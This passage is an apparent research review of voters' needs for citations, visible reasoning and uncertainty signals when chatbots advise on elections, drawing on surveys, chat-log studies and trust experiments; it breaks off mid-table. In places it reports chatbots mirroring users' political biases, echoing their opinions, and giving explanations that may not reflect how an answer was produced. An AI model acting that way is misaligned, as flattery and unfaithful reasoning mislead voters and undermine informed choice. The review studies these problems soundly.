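# What users need from source citations and visible reasoning when AI gives advice on political questions

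## What is an AI adviser on political questions being asked to disclose?

People now ask general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini which candidate to back, how to vote on a ballot measure and what to think about disputed policies. A chatbot that answers is acting as an adviser, and it can disclose its sources, its reasoning, how sure it is and the instructions it works under. Each of these disclosures might help people tell good advice from bad, but it might also just make the advice more convincing, whether or not it is good. Much of the research on the subject tries to separate these two effects.

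A voter in Los Angeles got advice of this kind before the city's primary election on June 2, 2026. Mia Taylor, who calls herself a liberal Democrat, photographed her ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whom to vote for. Claude declined, according to *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a New York Times story republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Taylor then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting, and Claude linked to voter guides and described each race. Her hardest choice was the mayor's race, where she wanted to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a City Council member.

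Pratt came third and was eliminated. Raman beat Bass in November. On November 5, *Raman Wins LA Mayor's Race; Bass Concedes, Promises Smooth Transition* (2026) reported a count of 52.7% to 47.3%.

### How many people ask

Taylor belongs to a small minority, at least on the most direct measure. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults, conducted from October 12 to 18, in which 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of these users wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 65% wanted to know about candidates' lives and careers. Forty percent, or about 3% of all adults, sought suggestions about how to choose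 whom to vote for. The 40% figure is based on 427 respondents, has a margin of error of 5.7 points, and includes both people who wanted to be told whom to vote for and people who wanted help working out how to decide. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described both kinds of voters in early October, when voting had already begun.

Many more people could start asking. *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's broader report from June (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, 42% use them to search for information and 13% use them to get news. The published list of chatbot uses that Pew asked about had no item for politics or elections. Sixty percent of adults also read the AI summaries above search results, so someone who searches for a candidate's name may get an AI answer about an election without thinking of it as using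 a chatbot. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, found that 56% never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves many more than 8% who sometimes do. The 8% figure comes from a Pew question about one set of elections, while Verasight asked about politics in general.

Logs of real conversations record what people type rather than what they remember typing. For *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) collected 4.30 million conversations from three public datasets spanning 2023 to 2025 and used language models to label the users' messages. Politics came up in 3.9% of the conversations, under a broad definition that includes benefit forms, court rulings and letters to agencies. In the largest dataset, only 4.8% of the political conversations concerned elections and voting.

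Most of the 248,935 political messages made practical requests: 64.7% sought information or an explanation, 13.0% asked for help with writing, and 11.8% asked the model to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document. Another 9.4% stated or argued an opinion. The users had either consented to the release of their chats or shared them publicly, so these figures are not population estimates. The labels are also rough, because human coders and the model agreed on the purpose of a message about 64% of the time.

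Political advice from chatbots may not be rare, because a request for information can also serve as a request for advice. Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta also quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's story, asked ChatGPT which candidate in a Georgia primary was the most libertarian. It did not name anyone at first, so he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, and it named Brad Raffensperger. His question was nominally about public records, but the answer served as a recommendation. Zu also found that politics turns up more often in longer conversations. In the largest dataset, it appeared in 2.6% of conversations with a single user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Both Taylor and Johnson got their recommendation on a later attempt, after they had told the system something about their own politics.

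### Four things a system can show

Source attribution means showing where the content of an answer comes from, usually by linking citations to particular claims. It typically relies on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system turns the user's question into a search, fetches documents or passages, and places them in the model's input next to the question. The model then writes its answer from that material and attaches links. This can fail if the search fetches poor or one-sided material, or if the model writes something that the fetched page does not support.

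Political material makes the first failure more likely. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the Times that election tools would ideally draw on a curated and verified database. Existing tools draw on the open web, and he thinks they probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Campaign strategists have noticed and begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. Even accurate citations could therefore reflect who published the most. Velez did not dismiss the tools, noting that few voters will spend hours at the county clerk's office and that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search over a chatbot.

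Many current models produce a long stretch of text, called a reasoning trace, before they give an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not show users the trace. Users instead see a reasoning summary, which appears to be a summary of the trace. A system can also write a post-hoc explanation, a justification composed after the answer. All three may read like an account of how the model reached its answer but lack faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. For example, a model could give a clear and sound argument for voting for Bass that played no part in its choice of Bass.

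**Uncertainty.** A confidence indicator is a label, number or phrase that shows the user how sure the system is. It is especially important in elections because much of the advice depends on forecasts, and because chatbots tend to sound as authoritative about who is leading in the polls as they do about where to vote.

**Instructions and leanings.** Companies that build or deploy chatbots give them standing instructions that users normally do not see. Intent disclosure means telling users what a system has been instructed to achieve, and by whom. Anthropic, for example, has said publicly that it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. But a model can also pick up a political lean in training without anybody having asked for it, so a company could publish every instruction and still not disclose the lean.

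The user also influences the answer. David Rand, a professor at Cornell University who studies AI and political persuasion, warned that these systems tend to mirror users' biases and describe candidates from the voter's own perspective. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reported that three Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers studying how chatbots answer voters thought it too soon for firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy. But Adam Berinsky, one of the study's leaders, said voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source. If answers vary by user, a full account of what shaped an answer would include what the system had inferred about the person asking.

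### Facts, values and the step between them

A recommendation on how to vote has three parts: factual claims, such as what a candidate has voted for; value weights, meaning how much each consideration counts; and an inference from those facts and weights to a candidate. Rand's use of AI before a school board election shows these parts fairly clearly. He uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. The video could show what the candidates had said, but not what Rand cared about or whether the matching was any good. He tested the matching by checking his picks with friends who followed local politics.

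Taylor's case is messier. The factual part includes the election rules and the state of the race. In California's primary system, the top two finishers go on to the general election whatever their party, as CBS News' *Nithya Raman defeats Spencer Pratt to face Karen Bass* explained. A poll of likely voters by the University of California, Berkeley and the Los Angeles Times had Bass at 26%, Raman at 25% and Pratt at 22%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bass advances to runoff in Los Angeles mayoral election*. Anyone can check the rule and the poll figures against a source, but a source can confirm only that the poll reported those numbers, not that the vote would match them.

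Taylor's weights were how much she wanted Pratt out of the race and how much she cared which of the two Democrats or near-Democrats became mayor.

Raman is a democratic socialist whose base is younger and more progressive than Bass's, so for a liberal voter that second preference was not trivial.

The adviser is also being asked to disclose how it got from the facts to its recommendation. If Taylor's only aim was to keep Pratt out of the general election, her vote would help most if it went to the rival most likely to finish behind him. In the poll that was Raman, by a single point. The count also showed that Raman was at greater risk than Bass. With 93% of votes in, FOX 29's *LA mayor's race* had Bass at 34.3%, Raman at 28.6% and Pratt at 25.8%, and CBS News reported that Pratt had earlier led Raman by six points in the contest for second place. So Claude's advice does not follow if keeping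 Pratt out was Taylor's only aim. It might follow if she cared most about who could beat Pratt in November, or slightly preferred Bass anyway. The newspaper story reports Claude's recommendation without its reasons, and accurate citations to the primary rule and the poll would not have supplied them.

This causes trouble for the popular goal that users should have "calibrated trust" in AI. Calibration has a clear meaning for factual claims. If a system says it is 80% sure of each of a hundred claims, about eighty should turn out to be true, and a calibrated user should be about 80% confident in each. No outcome can show in the same way that a recommendation was right. Raman's victory in November does not show that Taylor should have voted for Raman in June, because the other voters of Los Angeles were not deciding what Taylor values. The best one can ask is that the facts match the sources,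 the weights match the voter's own, and the conclusion follow from both. A single trust score for the whole recommendation does not show which of these standards it meets.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it with a rating. Reliance is what the user does with the advice, such as accepting or rejecting it. Trust and reliance do not always match. Johnson said that researching with ChatGPT felt easier, but that he was not sure everything was correct. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore voter, checked some of the links Claude gave him and then immediately filled out his ballot from its summary. Robert Siebelink, a Californian facing 61 candidates for governor, finished his ballot with Claude's help in under half an hour and called it the most informed voting he had ever done. His satisfaction is evidence of trust, but very little evidence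 that the information was right.

Some studies measure only attitudes, such as trust. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of retrieval-augmented answers, 21 crowd workers compared responses with and without explanations and judged which they trusted more. This design can show what people prefer, but to learn whether an explanation protects them from error, researchers need to know which answers were wrong and what people did with them.

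Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Palod and colleagues use the term appropriate trust for much the same thing, and they also define a measure of one way to fall short of it:

False trust rate = wrong answers the user accepts ÷ all answers the user accepts

In their study, accepting an answer meant judging it correct. They caution against using this measure alone, because a user who calls every answer wrong would look best on it. Strictly, the rate is undefined for someone who accepts nothing, but a user who accepts one correct answer and rejects everything else scores 0% despite missing nearly all the good advice.

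### Why the choice of measure matters

A hypothetical example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 factual answers about candidates' records, and 80 are right. A user sees the answers without citations, forgets them, and then sees them again with citations.

| Measure | Without citations | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 60 (75%) | 72 (90%) |
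| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 12 (60%) | 18 (90%) |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 68 | 74 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 15 points | 0 points |
| False trust rate | 12 ÷ 72 = 16.7% | 18 ÷ 90 = 20% |

A correct decision is either accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Without citations, the user accepts 60 right answers and rejects 8 wrong ones, for 68 correct decisions. With citations, the user accepts 72 right answers and rejects 2 wrong ones, for 74. A study that counted correct decisions would report that citations helped by six points. A study that measured the gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers would report, just as accurately and from the same behaviour, that citations left the user unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

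The user has become more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Because most of the answers are right, this increases the number of correct decisions. A user who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would make 80 correct decisions, more than the total in either column of the table. A higher total is therefore weak evidence that users have learned to judge answers.

The result also depends on the chatbot's accuracy. If the user's acceptance rates stay the same but only half of the answers are right, citations lower the share of correct decisions from 57.5% to 50% and raise the false trust rate from 44.4% to 50%. With these acceptance rates, citations increase correct decisions only if the chatbot is right more than two thirds of the time. This matters when interpreting experiments, because researchers often choose the error rate themselves. Palod and colleagues made half of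 the AI's answers wrong because false trust would be rare with a nearly perfect system. That is a sensible way to expose the problem, but their percentages should not be applied to a chatbot that errs less often. The gap between acceptance rates avoids this problem, provided people's behaviour doesn't change with the chatbot's accuracy.

The two kinds of mistake also aren't equally harmful. In the original example, citations lead the user to reject 12 fewer right answers but accept 6 more wrong ones. That is a good trade only if accepting a false claim does less than twice as much harm as rejecting a true one, which I doubt is the case for a voter.

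Someone who wrongly rejects a true claim about a candidate can still look it up elsewhere, but someone who believes a false claim has little reason to check it before voting.

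## What do users say they want?

A voting advice application compares a voter's views with the positions of parties or candidates. Germans used the best-known one, Wahl-O-Mat, 14.8 million times before the 2024 European Parliament election. The user responds to a series of policy statements and gets a percentage match with each party. Some people find this hard work. One user compared reading the results to walking into "a wall of text", and another only ever looked at the percentages.

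Zhu, Kempermann and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, recorded both remarks while testing an alternative, a chatbot that did the same job through conversation. 331 German citizens used it in the week before the election.

### A voting chatbot without sources

The chatbot first invited questions about the election. It then let users choose parties and topics, asked them to respond to ten policy statements one at a time, and explained how each answer compared with the chosen parties' platforms. Users who finished got a ranking of those parties. The median user spent about ten minutes and sent 15 messages. Only 39% responded to all ten statements, so most people judged the chatbot without seeing the ranking.

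The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with custom instructions and without retrieval-augmented generation, so it described party platforms from its training data and offered no sources. Zhu and colleagues left retrieval out because they thought the added complexity could affect how people perceived the truthfulness and bias of language models. Their study is therefore useful for learning what people miss when a political chatbot gives them nothing to check.

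Most of the evidence about what users say they want comes from ten follow-up interviews with people the researchers picked for their differing views on AI, politics and the chatbot. Nine of the ten said they wanted references. One of them, a 21-year-old man, explained that people who were really interested could then look things up directly, but he didn't say he would do so himself.

Fewer people made the other requests. A 53-year-old man was uneasy about not knowing what was in the chatbot's training data. A 34-year-old with a strong interest in politics wanted to know what vested interests the people behind it had, and said his trust would depend on whether he thought the information was independent. Another 21-year-old wanted an outside company to check the chatbot and certify it as neutral.

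The researchers turned these wishes into design recommendations, including citations to primary sources, information boxes about the training data and developers, and third-party audits. They also recommended showing explicit reasoning steps, which seems to be their own idea, since none of the interviewees they quote asked to see them.

Users rated the chatbot highly despite its lack of references. Of the 331 users, 56.1% gave it a 6 or 7 out of 7 for how accurately it presented different political perspectives. No interviewee could recall a specific falsehood. They said they trusted the chatbot for reasons such as its coherent arguments, its "scientific" tone, and recommendations that matched what they had concluded from earlier research. One interviewee, who disliked AI and had never used a language model, accepted the recommendations without question until the conversation turned to possible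 errors, and only then noticed that the chatbot had echoed their opinions and never disagreed.

Zhu and colleagues measured perceived accuracy, and the 56.1% who gave GPT-4o a high mark may have been right, since it may well have described the main German parties correctly most of the time. But users could not confirm that from the chatbot itself, so their ratings show that people can sincerely want references and still trust an answer that has none.

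The interviewees agreed that the chatbot should help voters start their preparation rather than finish it, and many thought users were responsible for double-checking whatever they learned. Double-checking is hard without references, because the user has to start each search from scratch.

### Who sees bias

Most users thought the chatbot compared the parties fairly, but 9.9% said it portrayed some parties somewhat more positively than others, and 1.6% said much more positively. Users further to the right tended to report more bias. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right), and each step to the right multiplied the odds of reporting a higher level of bias by 1.32. The statistical model applies the same factor at every step, so someone five points further right would have about four times the odds (1.32⁵ ≈ 4.0).

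The participants were not representative of German voters. The average participant was at 3.8 on the scale. The Greens were the favourite party of 23.6% of participants but won 11.9% of the German vote, while the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) were the favourite of 6.9% and won 30.0%. A sample more like the electorate would probably have included more people who saw bias. The participants were also young, with a median age of 30, and 88% had used Wahl-O-Mat before, compared with an estimated 37% of voters.

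Right-leaning users may have noticed a real slant, since the study reports difficulty in getting consistently conservative arguments out of language models. They may also have arrived more suspicious, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, proof of neutrality probably matters most to the kind of voter who was scarce in this sample, so ten interviews drawn from it could easily understate the demand.

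### How chatbot users check answers

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey about chatbot use in general, which polled 1,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov in May 2025. Everyone in the sample used at least one of nine AI systems at least once a month, and the researchers screened out 1,586 people who didn't. The results therefore leave out anyone who avoids chatbots because they don't trust them.

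Four of the six authors list an affiliation with Meta, whose chatbot was one of the nine systems, and one of those four now also lists OpenAI. The acknowledged funding came from the European Research Council and the Pioneer Centre for AI in Denmark.

Nearly all of the 1,000 respondents said they checked answers at least occasionally, though only 14 said they always did and 39 said they never did. The most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources, and seeing what other internet users had said about the topic. People were least likely to ask the chatbot for a confidence rating or to compare several chatbots. When asked why they checked, 58.5% said they wanted to be sure of the facts for themselves, 52.2% wanted to be sure before passing information on, and 38.9% said they checked when the subject was important or the stakes were high.

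The respondents were lukewarm about how well chatbots help them judge whether a response is trustworthy. Only 10.1% thought that chatbots "very much" provide enough information to do this, while 30.9% chose "quite a bit", 43.3% chose "somewhat", and 15.7% chose "a little" or "not at all".

Warren and colleagues also asked how important it would be to know when a chatbot is not confident in its answer. The share who rated this as important was highest for health (79%), legal matters (77%) and financial planning (72%), and lowest for everyday information (59%), relationship advice (58%) and role-playing or entertainment (42%). Civic and voting information fell somewhere between 59% and 72%. Respondents apparently saw a wrong answer about voting as less serious than a wrong answer about medicine. That makes some sense for an individual, since very little of the harm from a badly chosen vote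 falls on the voter.

People want to know when a chatbot is unsure but hardly ever ask it. They may expect to be told without asking, or they may not believe the confidence rating they would get. People also differ in what they take a chatbot's "confidence" to mean.

Two months before the survey, the researchers interviewed eight regular AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chat about the side effects of a medicine. These interviews give the most detail about what people want from a source:

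- They wanted excerpts from the source, so that they could see which part the chatbot had used without reading a whole page.
- They wanted links attached to particular claims, and tended to prefer a panel that unfolds inside the chat to a separate pop-up.
- They named mainstream news organisations, government websites and academic papers as credible, and judged sources partly by reputation.
- They disagreed about quantity. One thought a single credible source was enough, another suggested "at least 10 good sources", and a third wanted three sources from three different places.

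Some users had followed links to websites that did not exist. One admitted that she would probably skip the checking if she was in a rush, so people who ask for citations may not always open them.

We cannot learn much about voters from eight young people looking at a medical example. The request for a variety of sources may matter more in politics than in medicine. A drug's label is usually enough to establish its recommended dose, but three articles from outlets that support the same candidate may all leave out the same fact.

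### Whose sources should a chatbot cite?

A request for credible sources doesn't specify who counts as credible. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) points to some unusually direct evidence on this. The benchmark compares how conversations with language models change people's views with how deliberative polls change them. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Ten of the benchmark's 65 proposals concern the sources and perspectives a chatbot should use. They come from a forum on AI chatbots that Meta held with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023.

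*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports how 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States rated the proposals. The table shows the percentage who approved of each proposal about sources before and after a weekend of deliberation.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite only peer-reviewed science or discussions in major press outlets | 61 → 68 | 81 → 84 | 67 → 71 | 57 → 65 |
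| Rely primarily on globally recognised authorities, such as the World Health Organization | 78 → 77 | 81 → 84 | 78 → 83 | 62 → 65 |
| Rely primarily on the user's national organisations | 67 → 69 | 42 → 51 | 54 → 61 | 48 → 59 |
| Cite local media and national guidance, even if this contradicts the chatbot maker's values | 67 → 62 | 68 → 71 | 69 → 75 | 58 → 64 |

Every proposal ended with majority support in every country, but the countries differed in how they saw national institutions. After deliberating, Germans preferred global authorities to national ones by 33 points, compared with 8 points in Brazil and 6 in the United States. Brazilians also rated national organisations about as highly as peer-reviewed science and the major press. Support for national sources rose during the discussions by 11 points in the United States, 9 in Germany and 7 in Spain.

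The ratings are less helpful when sources conflict, because participants rated each proposal separately. In Spain, 83% approved of a chatbot relying primarily on global authorities and 61% approved of it relying primarily on national ones, so at least 44% must have approved of two proposals that a chatbot cannot follow together. The overlap was at least 46% in Brazil, 35% in Germany and 24% in the United States. These people may have meant that both kinds of source are acceptable. Designers can't tell from these answers what a chatbot should do when a national ministry and an international body disagree, which is when users would most need to know whose account it is giving.

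The first proposal has a different problem. It combines peer-reviewed research with discussions in major press outlets, so someone who trusts scientific journals but not newspapers had no way to say so. This is a serious gap for voting advice because there is rarely any peer-reviewed research on a city council candidate, so the proposal would often mean citing only the major press.

Other proposals concerned whose perspectives a chatbot should use when it explains the trade-offs on a topic. Participants cared a great deal about human rights. After deliberation, only 30% of Germans approved of drawing on national organisations regardless of their human rights records or treatment of marginalised groups. When the proposal excluded perspectives that conflict with fundamental rights or marginalise some groups, 70% approved. The same exclusion raised approval from 34% to 68% in Spain, from 39%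 to 62% in the United States and from 44% to 61% in Brazil. However, somebody would have to decide which organisations to exclude, and that question is part of the dispute over many policies.

Views on international organisations were more mixed. Between 55% and 63% in each country wanted chatbots to draw on these organisations' perspectives even where they conflict with local or national ones. In Brazil, support fell from 70% to 62% over the weekend.

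The forum also covered what chatbots know about their users. This relates to Adam Berinsky's worry about treating AI as a neutral source when its answers may vary by user. After deliberation, between 78% and 88% in each country favoured letting a chatbot use past conversations if it informs users and they can see and delete their history. Support was between 25% and 38% if the chatbot doesn't inform users.

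There are reasons to be cautious about all these figures. Meta sponsored the event, according to the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which helped to run it. Meta also selected the countries, all of which have many Meta users. Of the 3,974 people invited, 39% took part. Chang and colleagues report results weighted for age, gender and education, but this cannot fully correct for participants being unusually willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. None of the ten proposals about sources and perspectives mentioned elections. The ratings are also three years old, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) describes a follow-up forum that moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users.

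### What people do when they get an answer

Surveys and forums record what people say about chatbots in general. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines how users react to particular answers, using 489,283 chatbot answers and the user's next message after each. The conversations came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared chats, and WildChat, a collection of chats that users agreed to release.

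A language model labelled a user's reply as checking if it asked for evidence, for the grounds of a claim or for confirmation ("Are you sure?"), and as challenging if it said the answer was wrong or proposed a different one. A reply that did both counted as challenging. Of the 368,644 replies to a claim or recommendation that someone could check, 28.7% were checks or challenges. After a user accepted an answer, their next reply was slightly more often a challenge (10.1%) than a check (8.2%).

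This is consistent with the American survey, in which about 95% said they verify answers some of the time, because the survey asked about a habit and the logs record reactions to single answers. More importantly, the methods that people told Warren and colleagues they use most happen outside the conversation. Someone who opens another tab, finds that the chatbot was right and carries on chatting would count as having accepted the answer. The analysis also leaves out any answer that the user never replied to, including the last one in a conversation, after which the user may have checked it or voted. The 28.7% therefore measures how often people question a chatbot within the conversation, and we can infer very little from it about how often they verify answers.

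Biswas and Lin found that refusals had one of the strongest links to users checking or challenging an answer. When an answer contained a refusal, users were 1.83 times as likely to check it, relative to accepting it, and 2.09 times as likely to challenge it. In conversations that began with a search for information, the figure for challenges was 2.93. Chatbots that decline to recommend a candidate, as Claude at first did with Mia Taylor, may therefore get a good deal of pushback, although Biswas and Lin do not report results for political conversations separately.

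Disclaimers also came with more questioning (1.47 for checks and 1.67 for challenges). Expressions of uncertainty had a much weaker association (1.10 and 1.04). Answers with a web address came with more of both kinds of reply (1.73 and 1.86, in a model with coarser controls). The links may have given people something to question, or people who were already sceptical may have asked for links and then kept asking questions. Nobody assigned these features at random, so the study does not show which explanation is right.

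The second possibility has some support, because questioning is concentrated in certain conversations. Among the 18,847 conversations with at least five relevant replies, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned about 71% of answers or more. When users questioned one answer, they tended to question the next, mostly because of differences between conversations and less because of the order of the messages. The user and the task may matter more than how the chatbot words its answer.

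Biswas and Lin also detected language invoking research, experts, reports or some other authority in 31.9% of the chatbots' answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. The first figure is probably too high, since a small manual check suggested that about a third of the detected cases were false alarms. The second may be too low, because the saved records do not preserve everything that was on the user's screen. Still, there are too few false alarms to explain the gap. Nine of the ten people Zhu and colleagues interviewed wanted references they could follow, and a phrase such as "experts agree" may partly satisfy that wish without giving them a reference.

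The labels are also imperfect. One person reviewed samples of them and agreed with 89% of the checks and 92% of the challenges, but nobody measured how many the model missed.

**Looking for bias.** Users need some idea of what might be wrong with an answer before they can question it. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 254 people in the United States were asked to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Across 551 conversations, they often failed to find the problems they expected. Their trust in the chatbot rose whether or not they found any, and people who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag problems.

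Some of this increase could have come just from using a chatbot that worked well. The researchers think that participants relied on surface cues, such as performance and usefulness, and treated the chatbot's outputs as deliberate and reasoned. But a voter who asks a chatbot a few questions about each party and sees no slant has learned little about its politics, because a lean may show up only across hundreds of answers. That is a better reason for the independent audit one German interviewee wanted than any given in the interviews.

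### The requests, ranked

The table ranks the requests by how well the evidence shows that people want them. The order could be quite different if the requests were ranked by how much granting them would help people tell good advice from bad. Visible reasoning has the most surprising position. Some of the checks that Biswas and Lin counted were requests for the reasons behind a claim, so people do want reasons, but they can get them from an ordinary explanation without seeing a reasoning trace.

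| Rank | What users want | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | References they can follow | Nine of ten interviewees in Zhu and colleagues; reviewing sources is among the most common checks in Warren and colleagues | Strong for chatbots in general, moderate for voting advice |
| 2 | Notice when past conversations shape an answer, and control over that history | 78% to 88% support in four countries in Chang and colleagues | Fairly strong, but not specific to politics |
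| 3 | Sources from recognised institutions | Majorities in the same four countries | Moderate; unclear which institutions should win when they conflict |
| 4 | A warning when the chatbot is unsure | Between 59% and 72% call it important for civic and voting information, but few people ask for a confidence rating | Moderate |
| 5 | Excerpts, and links tied to claims | Eight young interviewees looking at medical examples | Weak |
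| 6 | The makers' interests and the training data | A few interviewees in Zhu and colleagues | Weak, and the sample leaned left |
| 7 | Arguments against the user's own view | Some of Zhu and colleagues' participants praised the chatbot's counterarguments, and some worried that it echoed their opinions | Weak |
| 8 | An independent audit | One interviewee; Tolsdorf and colleagues supply a reason for it but no evidence of demand | Very weak |
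| 9 | The model's reasoning steps | A recommendation by researchers, with no direct request from users | Very weak |

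## Do citations help people judge an answer?

The best-supported request is for references that people can follow. A user can open a citation and compare the page with the answer, or leave it unopened and take its presence as proof that the answer has support.

Trusting an answer because it has citations, without opening them, can be reasonable. Few readers of an encyclopedia look up its footnotes, because they expect an editor to have removed unsupported claims. But the presence of a citation is useful evidence only if right answers have citations more often than wrong ones do. If a chatbot attaches links to everything it writes, readers who don't open the links can't use them to tell right answers from wrong ones.

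In an experiment, people who open citations and learn from them should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, while people who trust an answer simply because it has citations should accept more right and wrong answers alike.

### Trust in random citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how the presence of citations affects people's trust in an answer. In March 2024, the researchers invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each, on any subject. They cut GPT-4's answers to at most three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

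Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some participants with citations got links to pages that a Google search had matched to the answer, while others got links from other people's questions. Every citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants saw its web address only if they moved the mouse over it. Even the relevant links did not show where the answer came from, because the researchers searched for them after GPT-4 had written it.

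Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Nearly all of the gain came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. The gain was small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings were spread).

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increased trust even when they were random. In their regression, which adjusts for demographic differences, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but trust was 0.27 points lower when the citations were random. Trust was therefore only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, and they report no test of that difference. They also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

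The design offers a better reason to believe the conclusion. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). In the others, a random citation looked the same as a relevant one. The checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. For bad links to lower the overall average by 0.27 points, people would have had to mark down the answers they checked by nearly three points. Participants who came across a bad link might also have marked down later answers, but the researchers found no such fall.

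Most of the 0.27 difference is therefore probably due to chance differences between the two groups of participants. If so, a random citation raises trust about as much as a relevant one when people don't check it.

### Does checking lower trust?

Participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Checking might have created the doubt, or people who already had doubts might have checked more. We can't tell which, because participants weren't assigned to check and rated each answer only once, which rules out comparing their trust before and after checking.

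Doubt probably came before checking in most cases. Ding and colleagues drew on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting people partly means no longer monitoring them, which implies that sceptics will check more. Their regression also used trust to predict checking. If checking had created much doubt, participants who found an irrelevant link should have become warier of the next few answers, but they did not.

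Checking a citation here also meant only moving the mouse over its number, which showed the page's address but not the page itself. Among participants given one citation per answer, 25% did this at least once, compared with 58% of those given five. Some of this difference could be because people are more likely to move the mouse over one of five numbers by accident.

### Do people prefer answers with more citations?

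Users also seem to prefer answers with more citations when they compare two side by side. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website between March and May 2025. A visitor asked a question, two anonymous chatbots with web search answered it, and the visitor picked the better answer.

Answers with more citations tended to win, as did longer answers, and the association was stronger for length (a coefficient of 0.334) than for citations (0.209). For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to read the cited pages and judge whether each supported the claim attached to it. An extra unit on the study's scaled measure multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.33 for supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.285) and 1.31 for irrelevant ones (0.273).

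The near-identical coefficients suggest that voters did not penalise citations that failed to support the text, but they do not prove that irrelevant links won votes. An answer with more links may also make more claims or cover more ground, and voters may have preferred it for that reason. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. They also found that models that reason before answering generally did better than comparable models that don't, while citing fewer sources, so an answer does not need a high citation count to win votes.

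The votes on Search Arena also do not fit neatly with the preference for established institutions expressed by Warren and colleagues' interviewees. Visitors slightly favoured answers that cited community platforms such as Substack or social media, and slightly disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the losing answers and suggest that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date. This criticism is reasonable and would apply to most questions about a current election.

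### What sources do to right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers, so they could directly measure whether citations help people avoid errors, which trust ratings and votes can't show.

The research began with a small think-aloud study in June 2024. Sixteen people each answered three questions with ChatGPT's help while explaining what they were thinking. Participants agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

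The participants then retried the same questions with suggestions for follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, though their confidence rose in 19.

Sources seemed to help when people looked at them. In 11 cases over both rounds, participants reached the right answer even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One question was about grains of rice that double on each square of a Go board. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and a participant who had first accepted the answer noticed the mistake after checking a source. But in 4 of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still accepted a wrong answer.

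The main experiment had 308 American participants and a fictional chatbot called Theta. Each person answered eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta was right on half of them. Its response could include an explanation, three sources, both or neither. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search the web.

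The table shows how often they accepted Theta's answers. The last three columns follow from the first two.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Correct decisions | False trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
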